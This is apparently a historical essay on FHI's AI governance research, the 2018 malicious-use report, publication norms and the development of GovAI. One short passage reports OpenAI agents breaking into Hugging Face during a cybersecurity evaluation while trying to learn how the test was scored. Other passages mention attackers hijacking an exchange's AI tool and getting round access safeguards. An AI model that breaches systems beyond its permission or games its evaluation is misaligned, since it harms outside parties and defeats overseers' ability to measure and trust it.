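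Defenders have used the same ability. Microsoft repaired more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security. Repairs are often slower than discoveries, though. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws its AI has discovered. VulnCheck counted 217 of them marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had been told about, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Brundage and his co-authors had imagined a similar gap in one of their fictional scenarios, where up-to-date computers mostly resist an attack but older phones and household devices do not.

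The prediction about victims' own AI has also come true at least once. In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by hijacking one of the company's AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the hijacking was the only new thing about the theft. The theft fits less well with the prediction that attacks would be hard to trace, because the FBI had blamed North Korea by the end of November.

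A few cases cannot show how accurate the report was overall. Brundage and colleagues gave no probabilities and wrote that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts, so the scenarios cannot be scored, unlike the survey forecasts of when AI would fold laundry. The physical and political predictions are particularly hard to check because Brundage and colleagues wrote so little about how often such attacks would happen.

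Separating misuse from accidents is also a problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. The evaluation organisation METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Because no person intended the attack, the report would not have covered it, even though Hugging Face needed much the same defences as it would against criminals.

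### Should researchers publish less?

Brundage and colleagues proposed further research on whether AI researchers should be less open. Bostrom had worried that openness would intensify a race between developers, whereas Brundage and colleagues were concerned about who else might read the papers and run the code. They suggested assessing the risks before publishing in areas of special concern, sharing some work only under arrangements that favoured safety, and using "central access licensing", in which customers use an AI system that stays on its developer's computers.

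Brundage and his co-authors asked for caution about particular kinds of research, and none of their four main recommendations called for general secrecy. They acknowledged that many useful tasks also have harmful uses, that code spreads quickly, and that limiting its spread "would likely be difficult to achieve". These points provide much of the evidence for the objection that secrecy would hamper defenders and honest researchers without stopping attackers for long.

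OpenAI soon tried something similar. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that generated text, for fear that people would use it to deceive others. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger and of keeping independent researchers from studying the model. OpenAI replied that it was unsure the decision was right, but that the field would eventually need rules about publication and had to begin working on them. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

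Central access has since become the normal way to sell the most capable models, largely because companies do not want to give away something so expensive to make. Anthropic also uses it to control who can use which capabilities. In November 2026 it released one version of its latest model to the public with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and let organisations working in those fields apply for another. The attackers that the National Cyber Security Centre described had got around such controls by buying resold access or using open models. A developer can make its own model harder to misuse, but it can do little about criminals who are willing to use a model that is some months behind.

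## How did AI strategy at FHI become the Governance of AI Program?

In the last quarter of 2017 FHI launched the Governance of AI Program, with Nick Bostrom and the political scientist Allan Dafoe as co-directors. FHI said the programme would follow current uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but would mainly study advanced systems that nobody had built yet. FHI had been doing such research for several years under the name AI strategy, partly through SAIRC.

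### From Yale to Oxford

Dafoe was an assistant professor at Yale who studied the causes of war, including how concern for reputation and honour leads countries to fight. In 2016 he and Carrick Flynn set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group, made up mostly of volunteers, to help researchers and political leaders find the best strategy for developing AI. Flynn was fairly new to the field. He had first come to FHI from the United States at four days' notice, on a three-week contract as an office manager, as he recalled in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017).

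In its review of 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute wrote that it was recruiting a leading specialist in international relations from a top American university. It didn't name the person, but the description fits Dafoe.

Sources disagree about when Dafoe moved from Yale to FHI, mainly because he worked at FHI for a time while Yale still employed him. Sandberg writes that Dafoe joined FHI in 2017. Yale received $299,320 for his research in July of that year, according to Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI*. Open Philanthropy, which recommended the grant, expected him to do part of the work at FHI over the following year. The money would pay for two research assistants, travel, conferences, Dafoe's relocation and some of his salary.

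An Oxford listing for a talk that October still gave Dafoe's affiliation as Yale, and his slides for a December workshop named both Yale and Oxford. By May 2018 he was a senior research fellow in the international politics of AI at Oxford. Open Philanthropy later gave Oxford a further £323,646 for his work. The Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* page places his Yale professorship "before 2016", which is too early.

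The organisation's own founding date is also confusing, because it changed its name and status several times.

| Year | Name | Home |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Global Politics of AI Research Group | Yale, with help from FHI |
| 2017 | Governance of AI Program | FHI |
| 2018 | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | FHI |
| 2021 | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Independent non-profit |

GovAI's website dates its founding to 2018 and treats the earlier groups as predecessors. But in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI described itself as ten years old, counting from the group at Yale. The 2018 change was mostly in name. GovAI's *Annual Report 2018* explains that "Center" was meant to signal how much the team had grown and how much more it planned to grow. GovAI then had five full-time researchers. For a history of FHI, 2017 is the most useful date, because the institute first had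 a governance programme with its own directors that year.

### Why safety research might not be enough

Sandberg writes that FHI took up governance because a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough. Somebody would still have to make sure that developers used it.

Dafoe gave a more specific version of this argument at an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2017. Some people had suggested that making an AI system do what its makers want may not be very hard with enough time to test the finished system, but is almost impossible without it. If so, much depends on whether developers have the time and incentive to run the tests, which a company lacks if it expects a rival to overtake it within a month.

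Nobody knew how much time or money safety would take. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, his slides for the December workshop, Dafoe suggested that it might add between 10 and 1,000 per cent to the cost of development. At 10 per cent, many developers would probably pay without much persuasion. At 1,000 per cent, a careful developer would fall far behind a careless one unless an agreement or law restrained both. The slides also allowed for a worse case, in which building safe AI is like landing on the moon without a single test launch. Better incentives would then help little, and the obvious policy would be not to build the system. But Dafoe told the Boston audience that stopping AI progress was politically infeasible, so his case for governance was strongest if safety was expensive but possible.

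Dafoe also had to explain why anyone should study events that might never happen, and he did so using his earlier subject, war. Most wars kill relatively few people, and the two world wars account for most war deaths. A researcher who wants to prevent deaths should therefore study the largest wars first, even though they are rare. If that pattern extends to wars larger than any so far, most of the expected harm comes from wars that would kill a billion people or more. Dafoe acknowledged that there were no data on such wars and that his figures were only an aid to thinking. He thought AI deserved attention for a similar reason, because the median respondent in the survey he had helped run gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

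Miles Brundage wrote a career guide, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good through their work. It came out shortly before his interview of 6 June 2017, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017). Like Dafoe, Brundage warned in the guide that bad policy could lead to disaster even if researchers learned to control a machine intelligence. An AI that shared its user's aims could still cause trouble. If the user wanted it to make money, for example, it might break the law in ways that nobody had foreseen during testing.

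Brundage argued for starting early because policies can take a long time to put into practice, some questions are easier to settle before companies and governments have fixed interests in the answers, and AI might advance suddenly.

He estimated that less than 10 per cent of work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems. The rest covered subjects such as driverless cars and drones. He called his list of places doing serious long-term research nearly comprehensive, yet the version 80,000 Hours updated after 2017 has only eight entries, including GovAI, the Cambridge centres, OpenAI and DeepMind. He thought research would probably do more good than campaigning for the time being, because there were few good proposals to campaign for, and he urged people with research experience to consider it.

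### The research agenda

Dafoe wrote the first draft of a research agenda in July 2017 and published version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) defines the governance problem as devising "global norms, policies, and institutions" that best ensure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI, meaning systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018. Unlike safety research, which is about how people build AI, governance research is about the institutions in which they build and use it.

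Dafoe illustrates the problem with a scenario. A leading laboratory concludes that, with a big effort, it could build systems within 6 to 24 months that outperform people at tasks such as cyber operations, persuasion or AI research. It does not know which ability will come first or how hard the systems will be to make safe. Governance researchers should be able to tell the laboratory, and the governments watching it, what to do next.

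He lists four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- A government could use surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons to establish a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow.
- AI could cause a war between great powers, for example by tempting one of them to strike first while it has an advantage.
- Superhuman systems could pursue goals that conflict with human values.
- Competition could force everyone to give up what they care about, because those who refused would lose their wealth and power to those who did not.

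Only the third of these is the control problem from *Superintelligence*. The agenda therefore covers much more than how to get developers to adopt safety research, and some of the dangers would remain even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

Dafoe divides the research into three "clusters" and compares them to the work of planning a new city.

| Cluster | In the city | Sample questions |
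|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | The price and strength of steel | Will AI improve gradually or gain many abilities at once? Could outsiders tell whether a system is safe? |
| AI politics | What developers, residents and businesses want, and how they might harm one another | Would AI surveillance make dictatorships more durable? When would a government take control of AI research? How could rivals escape a race? |
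| Ideal governance | A plan for the best city that people could agree to build | What values should global institutions serve? How could they reassure powerful states and companies? |

The agenda takes up the speed of progress first, because if most important abilities arrived together there would be little point in studying the order in which they might appear. One way this could happen is through a bottleneck. Suppose progress depends on three inputs and the scarcest of them sets the limit:

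progress = min(X, Y, Z)

If algorithms are at 0 while data and computing power are both at 1, progress is 0. An advance that raises algorithms to 1 also raises progress to 1, because the data and computing power were already available. Dafoe calls such an unused stock of an input an overhang. If data were also at 0, the same advance would achieve nothing. This is only an illustration, since in practice developers can often make up for a shortage of one input with more of another, but it shows how steady work on each part of a technology can produce a sudden jump in the whole.

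On politics, Dafoe was especially concerned that talk of an arms race might start one. In an interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said that a country that believes another regards AI as a decisive weapon has to prepare for how the other may behave, even if it does not share that view. His example was Vladimir Putin's widely reported remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin made the remark while commenting on students' science projects, and added that Russia would share its AI with others. Dafoe's agenda nevertheless has two sections on races, though it also cites a paper on the harm that such language can do.

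The third cluster draws on the history of nuclear weapons. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, tried to identify the steps in nuclear production that a country would be unlikely to take unless it wanted a bomb, so that inspectors could concentrate on those. Dafoe told Robert Wiblin, his interviewer, that AI would be harder to control in this way, because a system built for a harmless task can often do a dangerous one. AI is also much more valuable commercially than nuclear power, so countries have more reason to resist limits. In Boston he declined to say what a governing body for AI should look like, but he thought it would need a written constitution, enough openness for citizens to see whether the body was following it, and a peaceful way to replace its leaders.

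Dafoe writes that the right such institutions may be close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with the four dangers. They might plausibly be necessary, but their sufficiency is harder to reconcile with his slides, where he left open the possibility that building safe AI is nearly impossible. If so, good institutions could help only by preventing anyone from building AI, which he had already called infeasible.

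The agenda runs to more than 50 pages, and Dafoe warned readers that it could feel like a "firehose" of questions. He deliberately did not rank them. He suggested looking for questions that are important, solvable, neglected and suited to the researcher's own skills, but his simplest advice was to begin with whatever seemed most interesting. This approach is reasonable for a new field in which nobody knows which line of research will succeed, but it is less helpful to funders who can support only a few projects.

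### Present harms

By 2018 AI was already affecting decisions about loans, jobs and policing. An obvious criticism of the agenda is that it gives too little attention to the people these systems treat unfairly. None of its headings mentions discrimination or fairness. It covers unemployment, inequality and surveillance, but mostly as problems that might become extreme.

Dafoe's preface contains a reply of sorts. He writes that the focus on extreme risks does not necessarily mean that they are likely or that they matter most. He chose it because he was addressing scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already prioritized such risks. This would not satisfy a critic who thinks those readers have the wrong priorities.

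A better defence rests on Brundage's estimate that more than 90 per cent of AI policy work already dealt with nearer problems. If he was right, a few researchers at FHI could do more good by studying the rest. Brundage conceded that people who work on existing problems can be more certain that the problems are real and that their work is helping. He also thought that such work might give people experience and methods they could later apply to more powerful systems.

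Dafoe also argued that the two kinds of problem overlap. In Boston he said that long-term issues often resemble near-term ones "magnified a hundred-fold". He told Wiblin that existing AI could cause extreme harm without better algorithms if people collected more data and installed more sensors and computers. Governments could watch everyone, and autonomous weapons could fire on protesters when human soldiers would have refused. This is a good answer to someone who regards the agenda as science fiction. It does less for someone denied a loan by a biased program, because a rule designed to prevent dictatorship may do nothing about lending.

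GovAI had still not settled how far a focus on near-term risks conflicts with a focus on long-term ones. Its *Annual Report 2019* lists a paper on the question by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone among its publications for the following year.

### No firm recommendations yet

Jade Leung acknowledged in Creighton's *Governing AI* (2018), published three days after the agenda, that the team did not yet have robust policy recommendations. She added that much of the team's work was still framing the problem and identifying which questions needed research, and that the field needed far more people.

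A year earlier, Flynn had described AI policy as mostly stalled until researchers could sort out a tangle of large, badly defined questions, such as what the arrival of advanced AI might look like and which policies would help in each case. Very few people seemed able to do this, and he said he had tried and failed himself. He could not say whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, set up national AI laboratories, or make developers strictly liable for accidents. He thought it better to wait than to guess, because a law is hard to reverse once people have lobbied for it and passed it.

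He was confident of only three recommendations to governments: pay for safety research, commit to developing AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. He also tentatively recommended funding joint research projects in neutral countries. His colleague Brundage agreed that a race would be dangerous, but pointed out that a big new project might leak information and make AI more of a political issue. As one alternative way to prevent a race, Brundage suggested that governments could subsidise existing developers that agreed to inspections.

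An early draft of Dafoe's agenda, which Flynn quotes, had a fourth cluster on crafting policies. Version 1.0 omits it without explanation. The change suits a team that was not ready to recommend policies, but it removed the part governments would have found most useful. Dafoe wrote that leaders of governments and companies were asking for advice.

Waiting makes sense for a rule that would be hard to undo. But Flynn gave no way to tell when enough was understood to act, and governments were not going to wait for FHI to decide. The team also showed that it could advise on nearer-term problems by preparing much of the report on malicious uses of AI, which made recommendations in February 2018.

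### China and the first proposals

Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published in March 2018, was the programme's best-known early study of a single country. China's government had made AI a national priority the year before, and much of the talk about an AI race assumed that China was a formidable competitor. Ding compared the new strategy with earlier Chinese plans for science and technology, and examined how its policies would affect the supply of hardware, data and skilled researchers. He also devised an index of a country's AI potential and used it to assess China's abilities at the time.

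This question was more practical than most in the agenda, because Ding could check his account against official documents and measurable resources. The Washington Post, Bloomberg and many others cited the report. Ding later translated Chinese writing on AI in a weekly newsletter, which had more than 6,000 subscribers by the end of 2019. He also testified to the US Congress in 2019.

Several funders supported such work. The Future of Life Institute's page *Governance of AI Programme* (2023) records a $276,000 grant for research on China, relations between governments and AI companies, ways to verify agreements, and the properties of AI that might influence how states try to govern it.

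By the end of 2019 GovAI had seven researchers and 16 affiliates and collaborators. It had also begun to publish more specific proposals, such as the windfall clause, a promise by AI developers to share extremely large profits. Another paper recommended ways to use international technical standards to encourage responsible AI development. Leung, Dafoe and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer argued that export controls were at best a niche tool for governing AI.

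Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel also studied whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, a question that the report on malicious uses had left open. They used simple models of invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit flaws in software. In both, extra investment by the two sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. With software, this is because an attacker may well find a flaw that the defender has missed if both search a program only briefly, but if both search very thoroughly, the defender will have found and repaired nearly all the flaws. The result is useful for AI that does more of what people already do, but it may not apply to an entirely new kind of attack.

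### Leaving Oxford

The governance team became the largest at FHI. In 2021 it left the university and became an independent non-profit, GovAI, to escape what Sandberg calls bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the philosophy faculty. The faculty had frozen FHI's hiring in 2020, a serious obstacle for a team that had received more than 250 applications for its first five summer fellowships. Because GovAI was independent, it survived when Oxford closed FHI in 2024.

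Dafoe went to DeepMind, where he led a team on long-term strategy and governance while serving as GovAI's president, according to CSER's *Allan Dafoe* page. He later became Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance and remained on GovAI's board. Garfinkel now runs GovAI. Other former staff and fellows have gone to OpenAI, Anthropic, government, and policy institutes.

These connections give GovAI's advice a good chance of reaching decision-makers. They also create a possible conflict of interest, because GovAI studies how companies such as Google DeepMind should behave and how governments should regulate them. GovAI publishes its approach to conflicts of interest, but readers still have reason to check whether its conclusions suit the companies.

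In 2026 GovAI mainly studies the threat that general-purpose AI may pose to security, now and as systems become more powerful. It also supports work on unemployment, inequality, privacy and unaccountable decisions by companies, so it gives present harms more attention than the headings of the 2018 agenda did. Its researchers ask how developers should decide what to release, how governments can regulate them, what countries can do together, and how control over computing power could affect the outcome.

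Training people is now the other half of GovAI's work. Its *Annual Report 2025* attributes this to a shortage of expertise in governments and other institutions. From January to April 2026, a group of fellows worked on research projects under GovAI's supervision. GovAI also lists recent publications, including a survey of 185 officials about their use of AI, a study of when AI could enable drones to operate on their own in contested areas, and work on how to govern an intelligence explosion.
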